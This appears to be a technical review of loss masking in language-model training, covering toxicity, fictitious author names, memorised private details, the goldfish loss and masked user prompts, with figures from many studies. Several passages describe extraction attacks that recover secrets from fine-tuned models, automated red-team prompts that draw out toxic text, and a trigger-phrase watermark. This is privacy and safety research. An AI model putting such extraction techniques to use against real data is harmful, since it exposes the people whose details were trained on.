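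One method, filtering, discards any document whose average toxicity is too high. Another applies an unlikelihood loss to toxic sentences. A third, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and trains normally on everything. To use the model, the developer starts its text with the "good" marker.

Korbak and colleagues first let the models write without a prompt. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, with filtering second best. Then they had another language model write prompts, over ten rounds, to draw out offensive text. The unlikelihood model resisted these prompts best by far. The worst prompt found for each model produced an average toxicity of 0.96 after ordinary training, 0.16 after conditional training and 0.008 after unlikelihood training.

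Many of the attack prompts were strings of insults, so the models were continuing abuse already in the prompt. In the worked calculation, unlikelihood training has its largest advantage in this situation. The evidence is indirect because Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents and did not train a masked model.

Although the unlikelihood model was robust, it averaged only 68.8 after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 72.1 for ordinary training, 71.4 for conditional training and 71.0 for filtering. It also had very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. Some of its low toxicity may come from being a worse model of English, although its samples were only slightly more repetitive than usual. When the target was personal information instead of toxicity, the unlikelihood model was the least robust to attack.

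Korbak and colleagues also tried something close to a partial mask. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's loss by a weight that falls as the sentence gets more toxic. With their settings the weight was $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the classifier's probability that the sentence is toxic, so even a sentence that was certainly toxic kept 37 percent of its normal weight. In the "You are" example, a weight of 0.37 on the insult would bring its limiting probability down from 20 percent to about 8 percent, where a full mask would take it to zero. Korbak and colleagues found only a slight reduction in toxicity. (These models also did badly on GLUE, at 58.2, but they used batches sixteen times larger than the ordinary model did and so made far fewer updates, which may be the reason.)

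### A starting model with little toxicity to lose

Wang and colleagues chose OLMo because of its filtered training data. If a model has seen very little toxic text, any toxicity that appears after the Reddit run probably comes from Reddit. The same choice makes it hard to find out whether masking can reduce toxicity, because the model has almost no toxicity to reduce. A finding that masking left it no less toxic than the control is therefore little evidence of what masking would do to a more toxic model.

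Greedy decoding also hides some changes. Suppose an insult's probability after some prompt rises from 1 percent to 20 percent while a harmless word stays at 60 percent. The output and the toxicity score stay the same, as they would if the insult's probability fell from 20 percent to 1 percent. A user who samples from the model in the usual way, with some randomness, would notice the difference.

Wang and colleagues aim for a model that gives risky passages a high perplexity, but they report perplexity only for Dolma and non-toxic Reddit text, not for the masked tokens. With the same models, they could have measured perplexity on unseen sentences from the definitely toxic band. Splitting the result by position in the sentence would test whether masking lowers the probability of an insult's opening words more than that of its later words, which toxicity scores for whole continuations can't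 show.

All of these results come from one model with a billion parameters, in the last part of its training. Wang and colleagues say the next step is training from scratch.

### Masking toxic tokens from the start of training

The closest later test did train from scratch, though it was not a replication and used smaller models. (A 2026 experiment by Yuan and colleagues also masks known positions, but the masked tokens there are corrupted words.) Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, trained models on a billion tokens of web text, four times over. To find the tokens most responsible for toxicity they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training data counted for slightly more. They selected about 2 percent of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of each high-scoring one. With $T$ as the set of selected positions,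 their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives a loss mask, which Coalson and colleagues tested on a 410-million-parameter model as one of several variations. They sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts and recorded the highest toxicity score among them, so their test detects toxic continuations that greedy decoding would miss.

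| Training, 410M parameters | Highest toxicity in 25 samples, on average | Prompts with at least one toxic sample | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 58% | 20.80 |
| Deleting toxic documents | 0.36 | 33% | 20.60 |
| Masking selected tokens ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.30 | 26% | 20.78 |
| Penalising selected tokens ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.14 | 9% | 21.88 |

Masking roughly halved toxicity compared with ordinary training, without increasing perplexity. It also did slightly better than deletion, which used a toxicity classifier to remove whole documents. Coalson and colleagues attribute this difference to their better way of finding harmful tokens. Their selection also had an advantage because they scored tokens by their influence on other examples from the same benchmark.

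The penalty halved toxicity again and raised perplexity by about 5 percent. It is harsher than an unlikelihood loss because the gradient of $\lambda \log p$ with respect to the token's logit is $\lambda(1-p)$, which grows as the token becomes less likely, whereas the unlikelihood gradient shrinks toward zero. The penalty term has no lower bound, which may be why training broke down when $\lambda$ was above 1. Those models repeated tokens endlessly, and their toxicity scores rose above 0.80.

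In slides about *IF-Guide*, Coalson calls filtering the identified tokens "ineffective". If filtering includes masking, that word is too strong, because masking halved toxicity. The choice of tokens had a larger effect than the switch from masking to a penalty. When the penalty covered only the high-scoring tokens, 43 percent of prompts led to a toxic sample. Adding one neighbour on each side lowered this to 9 percent, but adding two on each side raised it to 45 percent.

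The evidence that penalties help most once abuse has begun is mixed. After deletion, 47 percent of offensive prompts and 20 percent of inoffensive prompts led to a toxic sample. After the penalty, 13 percent and 4 percent did. The penalty's advantage over deletion is larger for offensive prompts in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. These results do not compare the penalty with masking.

Coalson and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had already learned from toxic text, unlike OLMo, whose data was filtered. The penalty cut these models' toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, with almost no loss of fluency. They reported these results only for the penalty, so it is still unknown whether masking would lower the toxicity of a model that starts out toxic.

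## Names of fictitious authors

In the toxicity runs, the starting model's toxicity was already low, so it had little room to fall. In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues masked the name of the person the model had just been asked about, which the starting model wrote all the time.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 authors who don't exist, each as 20 questions and answers, so that researchers could test methods for making a model forget a person. They told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in the question and to write answers that make sense on their own, so many answers repeat the name. For example, the answer to a question about what Roshni Rahman is best known for begins "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of Chick Lit."

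Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone, for three passes, and kept the questions for testing. They masked the name tokens in one version, applied an unlikelihood loss to them in another, and trained on them like any other text in a third ("direct training"). They used the names to stand in for copyrighted text, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. An output counted as naming someone if it contained the first or last name of any author in the dataset. GPT-4o judged whether each output was fully correct, and whether it contained any correct information that was not already in the question.

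| Model | Outputs with a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training | 34.3 ± 9.2% | 28.2 ± 0.6% | 51.4 ± 0.7% |
| Masking | 4.1 ± 1.2% | 20.8 ± 1.9% | 44.0 ± 2.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5 ± 0.7% | 22.3 ± 2.1% | 43.6 ± 3.2% |

The ± figures give the spread over three training runs. With masking, the share of outputs containing a name fell to 4.1 percent, far below its level before training. This is the clearest case of masking lowering the probability of text that no term in the loss penalised. The masked model still gave answers, and it got six times as many fully right as the untuned model. It got about a quarter fewer fully right than the directly trained model, and the unlikelihood model had a similar shortfall.

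### How much of the fall came from the mask

The rate of names fell by 53.4 percentage points from the untuned model to the masked one. Direct training accounts for 23.2 of those points and the mask for the other 30.2. The two effects differ more as ratios, since direct training cut the rate by a factor of 1.7 and adding the mask cut it by a further factor of 8.

Direct training lowered the rate even though it trained the model to write these names, probably because the questions were missing. When an answer opens with a name and no question comes before it, the model has nothing to copy from and must spread its prediction over 200 authors. Many answers share openings such as "As a writer of" or "Yes", so each of these can easily become more likely than any single name. The size of the drop is uncertain because the spread between runs was 9.2 points, but the gap between direct training and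 masking is much larger than that.

Wang and colleagues did not train a model on answers with the names deleted, which would have corresponded to the low-risk baseline in the toxicity experiment. Such a model would probably do badly on the facts, since it would learn, for example, that someone writes chick lit but not that person's name.

### Why a pronoun takes the name's place

Removing the incentive to generate the names is not enough to discourage the model from producing them, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is. The untuned model had no incentive to write these particular names, but it often copied them from the questions. Masking every token of every answer would also remove the incentive, but the rate would stay at 57.5 percent because the loss would have no gradient. Something else must lower the probability of the names, and the calculation for mixed contexts suggests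 that the unmasked words in the same places do it.

The sample outputs show this happening. One question asks what kind of reviews critics have given Jaime Vasquez's works:

- The untuned model answered that "Jaime Vasquez has received a 4.5 out of 5 star rating".
- After direct training, the answer was that critics "have generally praised Vasquez's meticulous research".
- After masked training, it was that critics "have praised his meticulous research".

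Either "Vasquez's" or "his" can naturally follow "praised". The training answer has critics "praising his meticulous research", and the loss includes "his". Each time the model trains on a pronoun in such a position, the masked surname becomes less probable, as the insult did after "You are". The calculation also predicts that a penalty will add little where alternatives are common, and the unlikelihood model's rate was only 2.6 points lower.

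When asked about Roshni Rahman, the untuned model already used a pronoun, replying, "She is an Indian actress, model, and producer." Both direct and masked training corrected the facts, but only direct training replaced "She" with the author's name. The masked model wrote "is best known for" after "She", although the phrase follows the name in the training answer, so what it had learned with one grammatical subject carried over to another.

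The table model alone would not have predicted such a complete result. Every test prompt was a question, but the fine-tuning data contained no questions, so the preference for pronouns had to generalize from bare answers to answers that follow a question, despite the model's tendency to copy. This took at most 375 updates, the number in three passes over all 4,000 answers in batches of 32. Some of the remaining 4.1 percent may be coincidence, since TOFU's fictitious authors include some with surnames like Williams, Lane and Kim.

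One sample gives less support to the copyright analogy. The unlikelihood model's answer about Vasquez ends with "the sensitivity with which he handles complex themes", which matches the training answer word for word. The name was gone, but the sentence around it had been trained with an ordinary loss, and the model reproduced it.

### Prompts where only the name fits

A pronoun can replace "Jaime Vasquez" in almost any sentence about his books, but it can't answer a question that asks for his name. TOFU contains such questions, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) singles them out to study how forgotten data comes back. One asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date, and the answer is "The author's name is Hina Ameen." When the names are masked, "The author's name is" is close to a fully masked context, because other answers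 that begin this way also continue with masked names, and the model isn't trained to predict any other word there.

Wang and colleagues give a single rate of 4.1 percent for all questions, which is weak evidence of how a loss-masked model responds to prompts that leave it no alternative. If such prompts are rare, the model could answer most of them with a name without changing the average much. Nobody seems to have published a test of a loss-masked model on them.

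Whether the model still supplies a fictitious author's name would depend largely on whether the name is in the prompt. Suppose a user asks about Roshni Rahman and starts the reply with "The full name of this author is". The model would probably still supply the name, because it only has to copy it, which OLMo did readily before fine-tuning, and masked training does not directly raise or lower the probability of the name after that phrase. It would probably also supply the surname if the reply already contained "Roshni".

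If the prompt gives only the birthplace and date, the model has to recall the name from those facts. Masked training teaches it to predict facts after a name, and there is a good deal of evidence that this barely helps it predict a name from facts.

### From a fact back to a name

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave that name to the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. Then they asked new questions in both directions. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

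| Order in training | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

A model can give the wrong answer even if the correct name has become more likely, so Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference across twelve runs and four model sizes, and in eleven of the runs the correct name was slightly less likely. Neither adding other facts stated in both orders nor using a larger dataset helped.

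These models were trained to predict the names at the start of the sentences, while a model trained with the names masked is not. If that training did not let them produce Daphne Barrington's name when given the film, a model that saw the name only as input should do no better.

The curse applies to facts that a model has stored in its parameters. The same kind of model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so masking an author's name in the training data won't stop a model from naming the author when a user pastes in a biography. Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-4, which could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. They did not know what GPT-4 had trained on, and treat this result as tentative.

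Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found something similar using a different method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated how much various training sentences would raise the probability of "Zorald Pfaff" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference. The remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" itself, not from its link to the presidency. The same pattern appeared in English-to-Chinese translation, where reversing the order of the two languages in the training text cut its influence by at least a factor of ten in most cases. In the example printed in full, the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, but Chinese text alone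 scored 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues hypothesize a mechanism in which a network's lower layers represent the words it has read and its upper layers work out the details of the word it is about to predict. The layers have separate parameters, so training that improves the first representation of a name does not directly update the second. A name's context role and its target role would then depend partly on different parameters, and masked training would mainly affect the context role. Influence functions describe only small changes around a finished model, so they could miss something that develops over a long training run. The fine-tuning experiments of Berglund and colleagues don't have that weakness.

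Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and narrowed down its cause. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare, and that training on reversed text with the names kept intact helps. The result most relevant to loss masking is in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Google model on each fact twice in a row, first with some words hidden and then in full, with a loss only on the full copy. (They call this masking, but a loss mask leaves the words visible to the model.) When the name was sometimes hidden, the model had to predict it with the fact already in view, and it later answered 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the name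 was never hidden, it answered none. The name in the full copy still had a loss, but the model could copy it from a few words earlier. The model therefore needed to be trained to predict the name from the fact, not just to have a loss on the name, and a loss mask on every occurrence of the name rules that out.

As a side check, Yoon and colleagues ran a related test on TOFU. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had never seen ten of the fictitious authors on those authors' other questions, about birthplaces, genres and awards. The names were not masked, and all the answers printed in the paper repeat them. When asked for the full name of an author born in a certain place on a certain date, the model succeeded 0 percent of the time at every point they checked. The training was short and only an exact full name counted, but a model with masked names would be at a further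 disadvantage because it would not be trained to predict the names at all.

This suggests that the masked OLMo could not have named Hina Ameen from her birthplace and birth date, largely because TOFU's names were new to the model. A pretrained model may have read "the author of" followed by a real novelist's name hundreds of times, and masking the name during fine-tuning would not remove that knowledge. The mask also has to cover the right occurrences. *Surprise Masking* (2026) points out that two methods can mask the same fraction of private tokens and carry different risks, if one of them leaves every occurrence of some value exposed. A mask that missed only "The author's name is Hina Ameen" would still train the model on the one sentence that teaches it to go from the author's details to her name, as an outsider's question would require.

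Yoon and colleagues' main experiment could be used to check this. They took models trained on all the authors, applied methods for forgetting ten of them, and then fine-tuned the models on answers that gave other authors' names. The forgotten names came back, whereas a model that had never seen the ten authors still scored zero after the same treatment. Running this procedure on a model trained with masked names would show whether it behaves more like the models that were made to forget the names or the one that had never seen them.

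## Private details and memorised passages

A model can often copy a masked name from the prompt, but a phone number, a password or the fifth page of a novel usually isn't there to copy, so the model can write it only if it has memorised it. *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) tested whether masking keeps such text out of a model's output.

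### An invented email signature

The researchers put the same invented signature on 100 of the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the collapsed energy company. The signature gave the name "Blizzard T. Husky", an employer, a postal address, a phone number and an email address. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, on the emails twice, for three passes each time, first with an ordinary loss and then with the signature masked. Then they drew 100 samples per test and counted how many contained the full signature word for word.

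| Prompt | Ordinary loss | Signature masked |
|---|---|---|
| The signature's opening, up to the name | 100% | 0% |
| A single space | 47% | 0% |

After only one pass, the ordinary model already produced the signature in 86 and 15 percent of samples, and the masked model in none.

This small experiment used one small model and one signature. Zero successes in 100 samples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The signature has 59 tokens and the longer prompt supplies 11, so a model that got each of the other 48 right 90 percent of the time would complete the signature in only 0.6 percent of samples. A model that had learned the phone number but got the address wrong would also have scored zero.

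In a second experiment, Kosireddy and Lucas inserted the trigger phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each email with a line beginning "WATERMARK". The owner of a model trained this way could later identify a stolen copy by typing the phrase. The model trained with the phrase masked never wrote it in 100 unprompted samples, while the model trained without masking wrote it in 6 percent of samples. When the prompt contained the phrase, the masked model produced the watermark 89 percent of the time and the unmasked model 75 percent. Kosireddy and Lucas say this difference may be an accident of their settings, but the masked model had learned to respond to a phrase it had not learned to write. They leave open whether someone could recover masked text by probing a model's hidden states.

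### Why the signature needs no penalty

In the worked example, "pond" was a likely word after "You are" until training on "kind" and "late" lowered its probability. The phone number is improbable from the start, and only a loss on the number itself would raise its probability much. "Blizzard T. Husky" is a fully masked context because masked text follows it every time. Other people's signatures teach the model that an address and a phone number tend to come next, but not which ones. Even if the model guessed the area code from the town, it would have a one in ten million chance of guessing the other seven digits. A penalty could lower that chance further, but the risk is already small.

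Masking therefore leaves the number about as unlikely as it was before fine-tuning. Kosireddy and Lucas don't report testing GPT-2 before fine-tuning, but it could hardly have learned an invented phone number by then.

Other parts of the signature are easier to guess, and the mask doesn't remove the model's ability to guess them. Michigan Technological University has a public address, so a model that has read about the university may fill in the town and postcode. It could also work out most of the email address from the name and the employer.

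### A harder extraction test

*Surprise Masking* reports a test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that gave secrets many more chances to leak. The test used 100 invented private values: usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery passwords. Each value appeared in 100 of the coding conversations used for fine-tuning. An attacker then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of a value and sampled 128 continuations. The attack succeeded if any continuation matched the rest of the value, allowing for a few wrong tokens.

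The attacker extracted 66.3 percent of the private values when training used no mask, and none in any of three training runs when exactly those values were masked. This is much stronger evidence than the signature experiment gave, because here near misses counted and the model was far larger.

A developer rarely has perfect labels. The method that gives *Surprise Masking* its name uses a second model, which has not seen the private data, to score short stretches of text, and masks those it finds improbable. At the strictest setting this covered 98.5 percent of the private tokens. Using the same selection, the researchers also tried keeping a quarter of the gradient from the selected tokens and deleting every conversation that contained one:

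| Treatment of the selected text | Folder paths extracted | Recovery passwords extracted | All values extracted | Coding prompts solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 94.7% | 74.7% | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Masked | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| A quarter of the gradient | 92.0% | 0% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Conversations deleted | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 28.0% |

The last two rows come from single runs. Deletion protected the values about as well as masking, but it left only 293 of 11,250 conversations, and the model learned much less about the coding task.

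Keeping a quarter of the gradient protected the passwords but hardly protected the paths. In the worked calculation, a weaker loss approaches the same limit more slowly. A path like "customer_exports/records/archive" is ordinary words in a sensible order, so the model probably needs little training to complete it. A random 32-character password takes more training. A partial mask may therefore work for random strings but fail for predictable ones.

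Masking the same number of tokens at random did not help here, and extraction was between 66 and 80 percent. Each value appeared 100 times, so a token masked in one conversation was usually a training target in others.

### The goldfish loss

The goldfish loss of Hans and colleagues avoids this problem, because its hash gives every copy of a passage the same mask. It also works without anyone knowing which passages are sensitive. The rule is to mask a token if the hash of the $h$ tokens before it falls below a threshold:

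$$m_i = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(x_{i-h}, \dots, x_{i-1}) < \frac{1}{k}$$

If the values of the hash function $f$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting $k = 4$ masks about a quarter of the tokens.

If each of a passage's 50 copies had a fresh random mask, an average token would be masked in about 12 copies and count towards the loss in the other 38. The chance of it being masked in all 50 would be $4^{-50}$, which is practically zero. In their comparison, however, Hans and colleagues found random masks only slightly worse than hashed ones.

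A small $h$ can stop a model from learning common phrases. But one changed word alters the hash for the next $h$ tokens, so a larger $h$ gives near-identical copies of an article different masks over a longer stretch. Hans and colleagues suggest 13 tokens and acknowledge that near-duplicates could still leak.

For their most demanding test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. With an ordinary loss it memorised 84 of the articles verbatim, and with the goldfish loss at $k = 4$ it memorised none. The model trained with the goldfish loss still reproduced fragments about twice as long as those from a model not trained on the articles.

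In a similar run on the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, both models received the opening sentence as far as "perfectly normal, thank". The ordinary model continued with "you very much" and carried on reciting. The goldfish model wrote "you. They were not one of those horrible families". Its output first differed from the book at "very", a word that the printed mask does not cover, so masking some tokens can also weaken recall of nearby ones.

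The method takes more computation than standard training, because a developer has to process 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion target tokens at $k = 4$. Hans and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost identical loss on ordinary web text when the number of target tokens was the same.

Later researchers masked far fewer tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on passages from Project Gutenberg books, with $k = 50$ and $h = 50$, which masked 2 percent of tokens. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, each model generated the next 500. The score was Rouge-L, which measures how much of the true text appears in the output in the right order. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025) reports pretraining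 an open multilingual language model with the same masking settings.

### When the masked word is easy to guess

If 2 percent of tokens are masked, a 500-token passage contains about 10 masked tokens. A model that guessed each one with probability 0.95 would get all 10 right about 60 percent of the time, but with probability 0.5 it would do so only about once in a thousand tries. The low scores in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* therefore suggest that at least some masked words in a typical book passage are hard to guess. Masking would give less protection to a list of the months or a standard legal clause, because a model can learn the missing words from other documents.

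The goldfish loss is poorly suited to protecting short secrets. When $k = 50$, a 20-token password has a 67 percent chance of containing no masked token. At $k = 4$ that chance falls to 0.3 percent, but an attacker who gets most of the password right can try every possibility for the few missing characters. In the *Surprise Masking* experiments, the goldfish loss did reduce extraction of private values, but it also substantially reduced coding performance.

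The goldfish loss did worse on habits. *Surprise Masking* also gave each of ten invented programmers a quirk, such as ending every line with a semicolon, and measured how often a fine-tuned model reproduced the quirks. Masking exactly the quirky text reduced the rate from 24 percent to 1 percent. The goldfish loss with half the tokens masked only reduced it to 21 percent, and the share of coding tasks solved fell from 35 to 8 percent. A semicolon follows thousands of different lines of code, so the hash masks only some of its occurrences, and the model learns the habit from the rest.

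Preventing a model from repeating a passage verbatim still leaves much of the content in place. Hans and colleagues compared the meaning of each model's output with the original articles, using a score based on a language model's representations of the text. The goldfish model reproduced nothing verbatim but still scored 75 percent, compared with 97 percent for the ordinary model and 5 percent for a model that had not seen the articles. This protection may be enough for a copyright holder who objects to verbatim copying, but it does little for a patient whose diagnosis the model reveals in different words.

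Someone who already has a document can often tell that a goldfish model trained on it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a simple test based on the model's loss detected 98 percent of the training documents after ordinary training and 8 percent after training with the goldfish loss at $k = 4$. A more sensitive test, which allows for how repetitive each document is, still detected 88.5 percent of the goldfish model's training documents. This is expected, because the model was trained normally on three quarters of each document's tokens.

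*Surprise Masking* takes the opposite approach by masking the text that is hardest to guess. If a stretch of $m$ tokens escapes the mask, the second model must have found it fairly predictable, and a bound says how predictable:

$$p_{\text{ref}} \ge \exp\left(-n\tau\left\lceil \tfrac{m}{n} \right\rceil\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens scored together and $\tau$ is the threshold for the average loss per token. The bound is weak in practice. With $n = 4$ and $\tau = 3$, an eight-token secret could go unmasked even if the second model had only a 1 in 26 billion chance of producing it. The bound also covers only the simplest version of the method, and the extraction test used a different version.

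### Replacing or penalising the detail

In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) keep the first occurrence of each email address in the training data and replace every later one with an invented address of the same form, so that kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. Despite its name, the method changes the text rather than masking the loss. In their sample of 10,000 Enron emails, one address occurred 879 times.

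They prompted their models with 16,000 snippets of web text and counted the real addresses that came out. Averaged over training, the method cut extraction by 81 percent, while removing email headers with repeated addresses cut it by 69 percent. Perplexity rose by 6 percent with the method and by 24 percent with header removal. The invented addresses have a loss, so they compete with the real one for probability, much as "kind" and "late" compete with "pond". A loss mask adds no competing addresses. However, an address that occurs only once keeps its full loss, and the model also learns to write false addresses. Joshi and Smith did not compare their method with a loss mask.

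*Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) masks private tokens and adds a second term to the training objective, intended to make the model's predictions for those tokens differ from the base model's. This is a strange goal for a secret the base model has never seen, because the secret's probability is already close to zero and can only change much by rising. The term as printed falls as the private token becomes more likely, so minimising it would encourage the leak unless the full objective reverses its sign.

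### Secrets that the context gives away

A loss on a secret does not always lead to memorisation. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, with a loss on the rewritten version only. Each test email had a four-digit code that the rewritten version had to include. When the original email showed the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it once it was removed from the email, even after many repetitions. Models trained with the code blanked out of the original had to predict it from the sender's details, and could learn to recall it reliably.

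The gradient explains the difference, because when a model can copy the code, its prediction is already nearly correct and the gradient is small. If a password appears three times in one document, the first occurrence is therefore probably the most important to mask. The other secrets in the data also matter. In one of the models, codes that appeared only twice could not be identified better than chance when every code appeared twice, but they became easier to identify when the same run included codes repeated up to 64 times. A filter that misses many secrets could therefore make the rarer ones easier to extract.

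The best evidence against relying on masking to protect private details comes from hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries. Patients' and doctors' names could appear in the summaries but not in the plans the models learned to write. Even so, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave the names in the summaries clearly higher probability after fine-tuning than before.

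This could mean that the model memorised particular people, perhaps through the gradient that still reaches masked positions, or that it got better at guessing which names occur in German medical reports. The extraction results fit the second explanation somewhat better. Given the 50 tokens before a name, the model's most likely continuation was correct for only one name, both before and after fine-tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but they covered only 15 different names both times. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters showed no consistent increase, and in the real medical data fine-tuning sometimes made dates and postal codes harder to extract. A common surname is much easier to guess than a phone number, and training on similar documents can make it easier still, even when the name itself is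 excluded from the loss.

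## User messages in chat fine-tuning

As with the hospital models, developers commonly fine-tune chat models with a loss only on the replies and mask the user's messages.

Meta masked the user's question when training Llama 2 so that the model would learn to answer questions without learning to ask them. The Llama 2 paper mentions this only in passing, but Kosireddy and Lucas took the idea for their experiments from it. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) reports that the original open training code for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, also masked the prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) calls this the conventional loss for instruction tuning.

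Not everyone masks user messages. Some open-source code keeps the full loss on everything, and until January 2024 OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave prompt tokens a default weight of 0.01, against 1 for the reply. Chatterjee and colleagues write the general case with one weight for each part:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{reply}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

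Here $N$ is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. The conventional loss has $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. This masks every user message, so the opening of a user turn is a fully masked context. If masking a kind of text were enough to stop a model from writing it, chat models trained this way could not write user messages.

### Chat models that write their own prompts

A chat model sees a conversation in a template, with fixed markers showing where the user's turn and the reply begin. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave chat models only the markers that open a user turn, and the models continued with plausible user requests. It then fed each request back in the normal way to get a reply, and published the pairs as training data.

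| Model | Single-turn conversations |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 million |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1 million |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3 million |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 1 million |
| Gemma-2-27B | about 0.5 million |
| Phi-3-Medium | about 1 million |

The last two counts are worked out from the token totals because the published table seems to have swapped them. The 3 million requests from the smallest Llama model took only 1.55 hours on one server with four GPUs.

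The requests were also varied. More than half of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

A comparison with an older method, Self-Instruct, gives a rough measure of their quality. Self-Instruct asks a model to write new requests in the style of a few human examples. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce 100,000 conversations by each method, then fine-tuned the same base model separately on each set. They tested both models on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, the model trained on Magpie data won 20.2 percent of comparisons and the model trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.2 percent.

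Xu and colleagues say the method works "even when the instruction loss is masked during alignment", but they don't identify which of the seven models were trained this way. Llama 2, whose mask Kosireddy and Lucas describe, is not among the seven. The result is therefore good evidence that chat models can write user messages, but weaker evidence about how masking affected that ability.

The models most likely learned to write user messages in pretraining. Web text is full of questions and requests, and if fine-tuning puts no loss on what follows the opening of a user turn, it does not directly train the model to write anything else there. Llama 3's markers also contain the ordinary word "user", which can help a pretrained model predict what comes next. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the models keep "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions", and leave the question to future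 research. Fine-tuning may leave some trace of the masked prompts in the model, since gradient from the replies passes through them, but the experiments on reversed facts suggest that training on a text only as context does little to help a model produce it. Running Magpie on one base model, and on copies of it fine-tuned with and without the mask, would help decide between these explanations.

When Xu and colleagues asked for a second user message later in a conversation, the models sometimes failed to stay in the user's role, especially the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding an instruction about the role reduced the problem.

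### Masked prompts become less likely

Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned several models with the conventional loss on Tülu-v2, a public collection of conversations, and compared the average log-probability per token of its prompts and replies before and after. The prompts became less likely, even though they were part of the training input. The probability of the replies barely changed, except in Mistral-7B.

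So the probability of the prompts changed even though they were masked, probably because the model generalized from the replies. A model trained only on an assistant's sentences may come to assign higher probability to such sentences elsewhere, including in the user's turns. This would also explain the slips in Magpie's longer conversations.

The fall is compatible with Magpie's success, because Chatterjee and colleagues tested particular requests, while Magpie tests whether a model can write any plausible request. If every token of a 50-token message loses 0.1 in log-probability, the whole message becomes about 150 times less likely, but the model can still write some other sensible message nearly every time.

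### Putting some of the loss back

Several researchers have asked whether prompts should be masked at all, judging mostly by the quality of the model's replies.

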